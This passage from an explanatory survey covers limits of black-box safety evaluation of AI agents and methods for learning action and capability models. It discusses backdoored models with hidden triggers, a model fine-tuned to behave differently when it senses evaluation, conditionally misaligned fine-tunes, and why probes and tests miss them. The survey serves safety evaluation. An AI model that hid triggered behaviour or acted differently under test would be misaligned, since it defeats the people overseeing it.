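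The row with probabilities off by 0.1 needs a correction. Bellot and colleagues estimated those minima by sampling possible models, and the lowest value in a sample can be higher than the true minimum but never lower. If the error can affect the data on each treatment separately, as their definition allows, the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9. The difference is small here, but any sampling error makes the bound too tight.

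Training in several environments can considerably reduce the lead a decision needs to rule out its rival. Suppose the change fixes two independent variables, each at a value found in 80% of training cases. Both values occur together in 64% of cases, and the decision needs a lead of more than 56 percentage points among those cases. If the agent has also trained in an environment where an experiment fixed the first variable, only the second has to match. That happens in 80% of cases, so a lead of just over 25 points is enough.

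Knowledge of the causal structure can settle the question. If nothing hidden affects both the marker and recovery, and the agent's model reflects this, the cure rates seen when the marker is 1 apply to everyone. Treatment 1 then cures 100% and treatment 0 cures 50%, so the evaluator can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker assumption, that a recorded third variable accounts for the link between marker and recovery. Justifying either assumption requires information from outside the log.

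An evaluator who can watch the agent under many different changes learns much more. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent that responds almost optimally to every change in a large family. If the evaluator knows the agent's utility, the agent's choices almost always determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects that utility. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal.

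The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment A works only on patients with a hidden trait and treatment B works only on patients without it. The evaluator raises the share of patients with the trait until the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at 25%, its choices are consistent with a model in which A's cure rate among patients with the trait is three times B's cure rate among patients without it.

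This reply supplies the missing observations, so it doesn't help when the changes are too dangerous or expensive to try. It also needs exact answers to unlimited queries, and Levine lists how many real experiments it would take as an open problem. The theorem assumes that decisions don't alter the variables that determine the utility, but a file agent's deletions change what it finds later. The goal also has to be known in advance. Without further assumptions, behaviour can't reveal both the goal and the model, because many combinations of the two produce the same choices.

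In follow-up work, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result to agents that see only part of their environment, again by querying the agent on many tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that watching an agent's policy is not sufficient by itself. Unless someone separately checks that the agent performs well in the real environment, the recovered model may explain the behaviour and still be wrong about the world.

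### Triggers that are rare in testing

The second proof needs no theory of the agent's goals. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely except on inputs with some trigger. The trigger may be a planted password or something quite ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, though its owner encounters snow on nearly every trip.

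Some letters now change their meaning from the earlier sample-size bounds:

- *m* is the number of test runs.
- ε is the share of test inputs with the trigger.
- δ is the share of deployment inputs with the trigger, which is larger than ε.
- *L* is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, from 0 to 1.
- η is the chance of missing the trigger that the evaluator is willing to accept.

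A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random and estimates the average harm in deployment. The argument compares a safe agent with one that differs only on trigger inputs:

1. In deployment, the two agents' average harm differs by at least δ*L*.
2. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test input has the trigger, and the logs of the two agents then look the same.
3. No single estimate based on such a log can be close to both true values.

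For at least one of the two agents, the expected error is therefore at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. (Averaging the error over the two agents directly gives 2 in place of 4, so the bound is on the mild side.)

Suppose the file agent deletes without asking whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, so *L* is 1. The trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs. The agent then deletes without asking on 20% of deployment inputs, while the safe agent never does.

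| Test runs | Chance that none has the trigger | Expected error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.8 points |
| 2,996 | 5% | 0.25 points |
| 4,606 | 1% | 0.05 points |

About ln(1/η)/ε random tests are enough to meet the trigger with probability at least 1 − η. The last two rows apply this formula for 95% and 99%. The passive bound therefore concerns the simplest kind of missing observation, and it weakens as tests accumulate. If the trigger never occurs in the test distribution, ε is zero and no number of random tests will find it.

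An adaptive evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. To defeat this, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that each new input has the same chance ε of containing it however cleverly the evaluator picks. The expected error is then at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). (Deployment also has to involve far more inputs than the evaluator can try, because anyone who tested them all would know the answer.)

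This second bound is much weaker than the first, passive bound because it contains ε in place of δ. A randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. In the numerical case with 100 tests, the guaranteed error is only about 0.02 percentage points, and from 1,000 tests on the bound guarantees nothing. So it doesn't show that a careful evaluator who chooses the tests must miss a danger that is common in deployment. To show that, Srivastava relies on cryptography. Under standard assumptions, a trigger can be present in every deployment input and still be practically impossible to find from inputs and outputs alone.

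*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that respond to signs of being evaluated. Any finite set of tests can only narrow such an agent down to a group of agents that behave alike under test. As an example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. More tests of the same kind can't reveal this difference, because they never vary the feature that causes it.

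### What access to the model's internals adds

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to flag inputs likely to trigger the hidden behaviour. Srivastava defines the probe's quality γ as the share of trigger inputs it flags, plus the share of other inputs it leaves alone, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Estimating the deployment risk to within *r* is supposed to take (18/(γ²*r*²)) · ln(12/η) runs from testing and the same number from deployment. With *r* and η both at 0.05, that is about 61,700 runs of each kind for a probe that classifies 90% of both trigger and other inputs correctly, and about 987,000 for one that classifies 60% of both correctly.

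The proof behind these figures assumes that every run contributes to the average harm on flagged inputs, but only the flagged runs do, and this error matters when triggers are rare. The proof's correction for the probe's mistakes also fails. With the better probe, if the trigger appears in 1% of inputs and harm is certain on those inputs and absent elsewhere, the formula estimates the harm on trigger inputs at about 0.09 instead of 1.

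The part that estimates how often the trigger occurs is sound. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,150 deployment runs with the better probe and about 18,400 with the worse one. The evaluator must also know how accurate the probe is on trigger inputs, which is difficult without examples of them.

Srivastava's comparison also favours the probe, because only the evaluator with access to internals gets deployment inputs. If 20% of those inputs contain the trigger, running 14 of them in a sandbox and watching the outputs would reveal it with more than 95% probability. A probe is most valuable when it works without examples from deployment, which is sometimes possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) probed a model that behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously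 when it gave 2024. Their simple probes detected the hidden behaviour even though they were fitted on data containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

Probe quality varies a lot, though. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors by the probability that they rank a triggered input above a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, all the methods scored above 0.94. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, two standard detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. As a probe's performance approaches chance, γ approaches zero and the number of runs needed grows without limit.

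Larger models also make the search harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year US intelligence research programme on planted triggers. Statistical analysis of a model's weights worked best on small models. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

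### How closely trained models resemble the worst case

Srivastava notes that the bounds apply to worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. Some trained models do have unintended triggers, but these are easier to find than a trigger scattered at random.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such triggers using only inputs and outputs. In each round, a language model writes several hundred prompts that combine features such as "the query is in Russian". Another model scores the replies, and the features behind the worst replies get more weight in the next round. The search found failures in every model they tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For instance, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

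Murray and colleagues then rephrased the prompts they had found, 20 times each, and the failure rate fell only slightly. Because similar prompts cause similar failures, a search can use earlier failures to find a trigger of this kind. It cannot do this in the setting of Srivastava's adaptive bound, where testing one input gives no information about neighbouring inputs.

Training data can also suggest which prompts to test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed a remark in the prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled 33 answers to the fishing prompt would have a 95% chance of seeing at least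 one misaligned answer, but might never see one with the road-trip version. An evaluator who knew about the fish recipes could have guessed which version to try.

Another of their experiments is less reassuring about standard tests. They mixed insecure code into otherwise harmless training data. When 20% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. An evaluator who always used the usual format would log almost no misaligned answers and have no reason to record the format as a feature.

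Murray and colleagues relied on similar inputs to reveal a behaviour, but inputs similar to a planted trigger can fail to reveal it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats a hateful phrase when its prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method generated similar strings, including "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the outputs would have had no sign that these strings were close to the trigger.

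The same difference limits forecasts of rare behaviour from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, even when no such output has appeared. They fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

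The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the highest probabilities rise smoothly as the number of queries grows. Both assumptions can fail when there is an all-or-nothing trigger. Queries without the trigger may all have probabilities near zero, so the ten highest can't be used to predict the probability for a query that contains it.

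## Experiments that learn both bounds for an agent

Planning researchers have computed both bounds for programs that stack blocks or drive trucks and, more recently, for programs that choose their moves with a language model. Their methods need little data to learn what an action *can* do, because an action that works on one object usually works on others of the same kind. It is harder to learn what an agent *would* do when given a task. In at least one test, an agent built on a language model behaved differently in similar places.

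### Learning only what is sure to work

An action model lists each action's preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and its effects, which are the facts that it makes true or false. Suppose the file agent can also restore deleted files, and an observer records four attempts:

| Attempt | Deleted | Backup | Temporary | Unattended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
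| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | works |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | works |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | fails |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | fails |

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, ask how to plan when nobody knows the action model and no attempt may fail. One of their examples is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient. Their method can't experiment, so it learns only from successes, which here means the first two attempts. It reasons about literals, meaning facts or their negations:

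- A literal can be a precondition only if it held before every observed use. Three qualify here: the file is deleted, a backup exists, and the run is unattended.
- A literal must be an effect if some observed use made it true. Only "the file is not deleted" qualifies.
- A literal can be an effect only if it held after every observed use.

The safe model includes every possible precondition but only the certain effects. It therefore allows the agent to restore a file only if the file is deleted and has a backup, and the run is unattended. The last condition is probably a coincidence, but both successful restores in the log were unattended, so it could be real.

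The safe model can ignore effects that are merely possible without making its plans fail. For example, restoring a file might also create a backup if none exists. The observations wouldn't show this, because both files already had a backup. But because they did, the safe model also lists "a backup exists" as a precondition, so it allows restoring a file only when the hidden effect would change nothing. Stern and Juba use this argument to prove that every plan made with the safe model works, provided the agent's actions have the assumed form.

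In this literature, calling a plan "safe" means only that it will do what the model predicts. A safe plan can still do harm, for example by wiping a disk.

### How many examples the safe model needs

A trajectory is the full record of one successful plan, with the state before and after each action. Stern and Juba assume that the recorded trajectories and the future problems come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the safe model then solves all but a share ε of the solvable problems once the number of trajectories reaches

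(2 ln *d*) · (|A|/ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and *d* the most values that any variable can take. Their example has one truck, one package and three places. That makes twelve actions (six drives, three pickups and three unloadings) and two variables, the larger of which has four values. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 7,260 trajectories.

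Most of that cost comes from treating "drive from A to B" and "drive from B to C" as unrelated actions. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, replace them with a single action, "move", that has slots for a truck, an origin and a destination. One observed move then teaches the learner about all moves. Let *k* be the number of ways to fill the slots of a fact from the slots of an action, added up over all facts and actions. Each of these can be required, forbidden or ignored as a precondition, with three similar options as an effect, so there are 3²ᵏ possible models. The same argument as in Haussler's bound then gives

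(1/ε)(2*k* ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

For a similar truck world, Juba and colleagues count *k* = 6 and get 324 trajectories, however many trucks and places there are. Their count leaves out the package's location, which is in their own list of preconditions. Including it gives *k* = 8 and 412 trajectories. But on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, the learner needed at most two trajectories to find the true model.

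As with conjunctions earlier, these numbers are small because only the lower approximation has to be tight. The theorem also guarantees little about problems for which the planner finds no plan. Suppose 95% of problems are solvable and the planner solves 95% of those using the safe model. It then finds no plan for 9.75% of all problems, and almost half of these have a solution. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that the agent is unable to solve a problem just because the planner found no plan for it.

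Later work extends the method to richer actions, and each extension has a price:

- When the same object fills two slots, the log can be ambiguous. If an action has only ever been applied to one object in both slots, nobody can tell which slot its effect belongs to. Juba and colleagues handle this by splitting the action into special cases, whose number can grow exponentially.
- For actions with random effects, Juba and Stern (2022), in *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models*, keep the same rule for preconditions and give an interval for the probability of each effect. The method assumes that the effects occur independently of one another.
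- Some effects occur only under a further condition. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) proves a tight bound on the examples needed, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of literals in the condition.
- Some preconditions involve quantities, such as fuel. The basic method in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) never allows an action that depends on three quantities until it has seen four uses that don't all lie in one plane. An improved version can allow an action after one use. The worst-case number of examples for the basic method grows badly, although it does well on standard benchmarks.

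The basic method also assumes the observer sees the whole state. If the log omits a fact that an action depends on, the learned preconditions can't include that fact, so the "safe" model may allow the action in a state where it fails.

### VSLAM: the same log, read from both ends

A learner that uses only successes gets nothing from attempts 3 and 4. Aineto and Scala, whose sound and complete models introduced this topic, use failures as well. Their algorithm, VSLAM, applies candidate elimination to the preconditions and to the effects of each action separately. The rules for preconditions are:

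- After a success, remove from the most demanding precondition every literal that did not hold, and drop any least demanding precondition that did not hold.
- After a failure, take each least demanding precondition that did hold and add one literal that would have excluded the failure. The literal must come from the most demanding precondition. If several would do, keep one version for each.

On the four attempts to restore a file, this gives:

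| After attempt | Most demanding precondition | Least demanding preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (works) | deleted, backup, temporary, unattended | none |
| 2 (works) | deleted, backup, unattended | none |
| 3 (fails) | deleted, backup, unattended | backup |
| 4 (fails) | deleted, backup, unattended | "backup and deleted" or "backup and unattended" |

The sound model comes from the middle column and allows restoring in two of the sixteen states. The complete model comes from the right-hand column and allows it in six. If the true precondition is that the file is deleted and has a backup, the agent can restore in four states, which include the sound model's two and are all among the complete model's six. One more success, with a deleted file, a backup and somebody watching, would change both columns to "backup and deleted".

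Unless the log contradicts the assumptions, failures only shrink the complete model and never change the sound one. A log of successful work is therefore enough for the lower bound, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can't do has to collect failures.

Effects are simpler, because a failed attempt contains no information about them. The lower boundary contains every observed change, and the upper boundary contains every literal that held after all the successes. In the example, restoring certainly makes the file "not deleted". It might also create a backup or make the run unattended, since both already held before each restore.

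The sound model can ignore these doubts for the reason Stern and Juba gave, but the complete model has to allow for the possibility that restoring a file while somebody is watching makes that person leave, which is implausible but consistent with the log. To express such possibilities, Aineto and Scala let the complete model have several alternative preconditions and several possible outcomes for one action. They prove that both models are the best possible. The sound model contains exactly the transitions on which every action model consistent with the log agrees, and the complete model contains exactly those that at least one such action model allows.

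To test the two models, Aineto and Scala generated 20 random problems in each of four standard planning domains and solved them with an existing planner. Every step of the solutions became a positive demonstration. For negative demonstrations, they tried random actions in the states the solutions passed through and kept the ones that failed. The original domains were too easy, because problems after the second added no new positive demonstrations, so Aineto and Scala gave the actions extra slots. They used half of the demonstrations for learning and half for testing.

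The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the accepted transitions are real) and recall (how many of the real transitions the model accepts). A sound model always has perfect precision, and a complete model always has perfect recall. The last column of this table is a calculation from the counts and gives the score of a model that accepts everything:

| Domain | Positive demonstrations | Negative demonstrations | F1 for accepting everything |
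|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 0.13 |
| Driverlog | 169 | 903 | 0.27 |
| Miconic | 138 | 381 | 0.42 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 0.44 |

The complete model generally did better early on, but the sound model later overtook it. The sound model did better in domains with many more failures than successes, such as Blocks. Aineto and Scala explain that these domains tend to have strict preconditions, which are closer to the sound model's. The complete model was more effective in Miconic and Satellite.

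The scoring also contributes to this pattern. Before learning anything, the sound model accepts nothing and scores zero, while the complete model accepts everything and starts with the score in the last column. The complete model therefore starts ahead in every domain, with the largest leads in Miconic and Satellite.

F1 is also a poor guide for an evaluator, because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. An evaluator needs precision to decide whether an action is sure to work, and recall to decide whether a harm is excluded. The experiment supports using each model for the question it suits, so their relative F1 scores matter less.

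Aineto and Scala named three next steps: richer action models, noisy demonstrations, and choosing tests from the region between the boundaries. Work on the third has advanced in neighbouring fields. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) keeps a version space of temporal formulas, which describe how a run unfolds over time, and updates it after each labelled example. One of its two implementations encodes the formulas that fit the examples so far as solutions of a logical formula, instead of listing them, and uses a solver to find competing ones, smallest first. A group at Arizona State University has gone furthest in choosing tests for agents.

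### From actions to capabilities

An action model of a video game describes keystrokes, which doesn't show whether a particular program can win, because winning depends on how the program plans. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) therefore models capabilities, the things an agent can bring about by its own planning. In an example based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one capability is defeating the monster Ganon when next to it. Verma's *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* reports a user study in which people answered questions about an agent's behaviour faster and more accurately from capability descriptions than from keystrokes.

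This brings the models closer to what an evaluator wants to know. A capability model describes what happens when someone asks the agent for a result, including unrequested side effects, but not what the agent does when no one has asked for anything.

The early version required an agent that always does the same thing in the same state. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) dropped this requirement with a system called QACE. For each feature and capability, QACE considers three options for the precondition: the feature must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. It does the same for the effect. It then takes two of the three resulting models, searches for a test on which they predict different outcomes, runs the agent on that test, and discards a model whose prediction was wrong. Afterwards it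 estimates the probability of each outcome from how often that outcome occurred.

The team tested QACE on five simulated agents, including a café robot, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. They compared it with GLIB, which explores by setting the agent distant goals, on the four agents where a comparison was possible. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as the better version of GLIB to reach the error at which that version levelled off. GLIB was faster only for a warehouse robot with two capabilities, and only slightly. QACE learned from one problem with at most seven objects and was still accurate on larger ones.

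QACE is so efficient because it assumes that every precondition is a conjunction. With 20 features, it has to settle only 40 questions per capability (20 about the precondition and 20 about the effect), although there are more than a million states. But it can't represent an agent that follows "R and (B or not N)". It also returns a single model without bounds, so users can't see which predictions depend on the conjunction assumption.

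### PCML: two models that look for their own disagreements

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, drop the restriction to conjunctions and keep two models instead of one. Their system, PCML, allows any condition that the recorded features can express. It works as follows:

1. Explore the simulator at random and note which facts change. Each change that the agent might be able to bring about becomes a candidate capability.
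2. Ask the agent for these results in various states, and record the state before and after.
3. For each capability, group the tested states by the set of outcomes observed there. Two states belong together only if exactly the same outcomes have occurred in both.
4. Build a pessimistic model, in which each group's outcomes occur only in the states where someone has observed them.
5. Build an optimistic model, in which each group's outcomes can occur in every state except those that belong to another group.
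6. Search for a sequence of requests on which the two models predict very different results, run it 25 times, add the results to the data, and rebuild both models.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones. One version, PCML-E, tracks the exact probability of every state under both models. The other, PCML-S, follows sampled states that both models allow, because an outcome that only one model allows already distinguishes the two. PCML stops when its time runs out or when 20 tests in a row add nothing new, and it returns the pessimistic model.

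The file agent's original log shows how little the two models assume. If handling a file is the capability, the log gives two groups, since the agent deleted the file at 1110 and 1101 and left it alone at 0110. Deletion occurs only in the first two states in the pessimistic model, but can occur in all fifteen states other than 0110 in the optimistic model. The version space with all 65,536 rules has the same gap of thirteen states. PCML closes the gap only by sending the agent to the untested states, since it doesn't generalize to them.

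### What PCML found

Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with random testing, which builds models in the same way but asks for capabilities in random sequences of 30. They repeated each experiment ten times, or five times for the first three rows:

| Environment | What chooses the agent's moves | Result for PCML |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, a 7×7 grid with locked doors and lava | GPT-4.1-mini | Error about 60% below random testing |
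| SayCan, a robot with four blocks and a cup | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Error about 20% below |
| Overcooked, a kitchen game | A policy from reinforcement learning | Error about 60% below |
| Blocksworld with random outcomes | A planning algorithm, LAO* | Random testing needed 19 times as many executions to match it |
| Three blocks shown as pictures | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | Faster at first, then no further progress |

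The error is the difference between a transition's real and predicted frequencies, averaged over all transitions that occurred in either the real or the simulated test runs. An error of zero means the frequencies match exactly. In another environment, First Responders, the error of random testing stayed above 0.6 because some states can be reached only through particular sequences of requests, which random testing didn't reliably find.

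The learned models also revealed specific failures. The MiniGrid agent reached the north-west of the grid in 10% of attempts, and on the way it picked up a key and opened a door it didn't need. It fetched a blue key from the south-west in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. The SayCan robot put a green block on a yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower.

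Bramblett and colleagues also tried to generalize across objects and places, as the safe action models do, but the resulting models predicted poorly. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid and not from others, although the quarters were connected in the same way. Starting next to the key made it harder to fetch, which few evaluators would have guessed. For an evaluator, this failure to generalize matters more than the error figures. Safe action models need few trajectories because they are built on the assumption that a truck behaves the same way on one road as on the next. That assumption can be false for an agent run by a language model, and bounds that rely on it would then be narrow and wrong.

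In the SayCan experiment, the robot's object detector often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. If the recorded facts don't include the distance between the blocks, some of the apparent randomness comes from that missing feature. The 6% would then depend on how far apart the blocks were in the tests, just as the deletion rate jumped when the agent moved to daytime work.

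### What the convergence theorem covers

Bramblett and colleagues prove that once the pessimistic and optimistic models agree, both equal the agent's true model. They assume that the recorded features can express the true model and that the data include every outcome each capability can have in each state. With unlimited samples, the estimated probabilities also become exact.

The second condition matters most. Suppose the agent deletes a file in 1% of runs in some state, and PCML runs it there 25 times. There is a 78% chance that no deletion occurs. If none does, the state joins a group without deletion, and both models exclude deletion there. Their agreement shows only that no deletion was observed, not that none can occur. After 25 runs without a deletion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the deletion rate is still about 11%. Another theorem in the paper states that agreement is enough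 if the features can express the true model, but its proof assumes that the data already contain every possible transition.

The optimistic model also isn't an upper approximation before the two models agree, because it extends only observed outcomes to the untested states. Suppose the file agent has left every file alone so far. There is then one group, and in the optimistic model the agent leaves the file alone in all sixteen states. A version space with all the rules would keep deletion possible in every untested state. PCML still works as a search method here, because the pessimistic model predicts nothing for untested states, so the two models disagree and the search sends the agent there. But an evaluator who stopped early and treated the optimistic model as a bound on harm would judge every untested state safe.

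(The paper also uses "sound" and "complete" differently from Aineto and Scala. Its models are complete with respect to the recorded data, which means that they allow everything that has been observed. A model can satisfy this and still exclude things that really happen. The printed theorem calls the optimistic model sound, but the proof shows that it is complete in this weaker sense.)

In their experiments, Bramblett and colleagues scored only the pessimistic model, so the results don't show how far apart the two models were or how often the agent's real behaviour fell outside both. Before scoring, they also removed the rules for conditions in which the agent never achieved what it was asked to do. That makes sense for describing what an agent is good at, but for an evaluator, requests that always fail are among the most important things to predict.

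The data also omit what happens during an attempt, because PCML records the state only at the start and end. In the MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked experiments, an attempt could pass through any number of intermediate states. An agent that deleted a file and restored it before finishing would look as if it had left the file alone.

### Agents that change after testing

All these models describe the agent as it was when tested. If the developer later updates the agent, even a sound model may allow actions that no longer work. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, ask how to repair an old model without relearning it from scratch. In their example, a rover could collect rock samples with its battery half charged, but after an update it needs a full battery.

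The DAAISy system starts from the old model and a short log of the updated agent's behaviour. It marks the preconditions and effects that the log contradicts, then tests only those. The log reveals new abilities more easily than lost ones. If the agent now does something in a state where the old model rules it out, the log contains direct evidence of the change. If the agent has lost an ability, the log may contain no evidence, since it records what the agent did and the agent may never have reached a state where the loss mattered.

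Nayyar and colleagues detect losses by asking the agent to take the shortest route to each goal. If the old model allows a shorter route than the one the agent takes, something on that shorter route has probably stopped working. The method needs an agent that plans optimally on request, which is a demanding requirement for a language model.

They tested the method with a log of ten transitions per domain. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the model had changed, compared with an earlier algorithm that relearns everything. The earlier algorithm's figures are for reaching the same accuracy:

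| Domain | Queries, DAAISy | Queries, relearning | DAAISy as a share of relearning | Possible preconditions and effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 61 | 316 | 19% | 402 |
| Termes | 27 | 115 | 23% | 134 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40 | 29% | 52 |
| Satellite | 9 | 34 | 26% | 50 |
| Miconic | 7.7 | 32 | 24% | 36 |
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15 | 43% | 20 |

The saving reduces accuracy. When more than half of the model had changed, DAAISy's model was still at least 70% correct in five of the six domains, and when everything had changed, it was at least 50% correct in all six. Relearning always produced a fully correct model. DAAISy keeps an old entry wherever nothing contradicts it, so its errors come from changes that didn't show up in the short log.

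Keeping untested entries after an update is the wrong default for a safety evaluator. If an update makes the file agent ignore stop orders in unattended runs, and nobody gives such an order during the ten logged steps, DAAISy would keep the old entry, under which the agent stops. An evaluator who wants bounds should reset every untested entry to "unknown" after an update, even though this gives up much of the saving.

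### What the set-ups take for granted

The designs work best for finding failures. A failure that PCML records did happen in the simulator, even if the theory behind the search is wrong. The claims about what an agent will *not* do, however, depend on four features of the experiments that may be absent in deployment.

PCML and QACE both need someone to supply the features, as a list of facts and a program that decides which of them hold in each state. QACE's main theorem shows that if the list is too short, the learned model is still sound, in the sense that every condition in it is genuine, but it is no longer complete. If "a backup exists" were missing from the list, the model could present restoring as possible for any deleted file. It is fairly clear what to record in a grid with doors and keys, but nobody has such a list for an agent that reads email and edits code, where the fact that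 matters may be a phrase in a message.

PCML also needs a simulator, because it has to restart from any state it has visited and run the same test 25 times. For an agent that works with files, an evaluator can restore a state by copying the disk. Restoring a state is much harder when the agent's actions reach other people, because their replies are part of the state. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have a simulator and leave open when it would be safe to test an agent directly in the real world.

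The worlds are small, and because PCML makes no assumptions, the number of runs it needs grows quickly with the size of the world. Running the original file agent 25 times from every state takes 400 runs. With 20 features it would take about 26 million, or fewer if the agent can't reach some states. Bramblett and colleagues allowed up to two days for each experiment, and 12 hours for the 7×7 grid. The language models they tested were also small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the agents companies deploy now, though the method would apply to those as well.

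Finally, the agent must behave in the simulator as it would elsewhere. PCML defines an agent so that what happens depends only on the state of the environment and the request. An agent that remembers earlier sessions, or notices that it has faced the same room 25 times, doesn't fit this definition. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned model, which complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, would comply in every simulated state, so the pessimistic and optimistic models would converge on compliant behaviour.

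## When permission should rest on the lower approximation

An evaluator who has computed both bounds still has to decide how to treat the cases that fall between them. The choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be, whether a person can check doubtful cases, and whether anyone learns from them.

### Permit, review or refuse

Rough set theory has a standard way to account for the losses from different decisions. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, treats a rough set's three regions as three decisions: accept in the lower approximation, reject outside the upper approximation, and defer in the boundary region. The losses from these decisions determine the two probability thresholds that separate the regions. For permission, the set is the safe set, so accepting means letting the agent act, rejecting means forbidding it, and deferring means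 having a person review the case first.

Suppose it costs 100 to permit an unsafe case, 10 to refuse a safe one and 2 to review any case, and all other outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that a case is safe, the expected losses are:

- 100(1 − *p*) for permitting;
- 2 for reviewing;
- 10*p* for refusing.

Permitting has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 100(1 − *p*) < 2, which means *p* > 0.98. Refusing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 10*p* < 2, which means *p* < 0.20. Cases in between go to review. With losses *a* for permitting an unsafe case, *b* for review and *c* for refusing a safe case, the thresholds are 1 − *b*/*a* and *b*/*c*. If *b* exceeds *ac*/(*a* + *c*), about 9.1 here, review never has the lowest expected loss, and a single threshold of *a*/(*a* + *c*), about 0.91, separates permitting from refusing.

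These thresholds would have caught one earlier mistake. A tolerance of 0.05 cleared the granule with four deletions in 100 runs, although the agent deleted whenever somebody was watching. Its share of safe runs, *p*, is 0.96, so the granule now goes to review. But if only one of the 100 runs had been watched, *p* would be 0.99 and the evaluator would permit the same agent to act. Setting the thresholds from costs doesn't prevent this, because *p* depends on how many of the runs were watched.

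As *a* grows without bound, this rule becomes the strict lower approximation, which permits only cases with *p* = 1. Any case with *p* below 1 loses its permission once *a* exceeds *b*/(1 − *p*), because review then has the lower expected loss. For *p* = 0.999, that limit is 2,000. The limit is much lower in a small granule that contains an unsafe state. If a granule has four equally likely states and at least one is unsafe, *p* is at most 0.75, so any loss above 8 gives the same result as the strict rule.

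The refusal threshold doesn't depend on *a*, so it stays at 0.20. As the loss from review falls to zero, the permission threshold moves to 1 and the refusal threshold to 0, which gives Pawlak's lower and upper approximations. A strict rule can therefore be right even for minor harms, if the loss from review is close to zero.

An evaluator who has the bounds but no probabilities can compare worst cases instead. In the gap, the worst-case loss is 100 for permitting, 10 for refusing and 2 for reviewing, so the evaluator sends every case in the gap to review.

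### What moves the thresholds

| Situation | Permit above | Refuse below |
|---|---|---|
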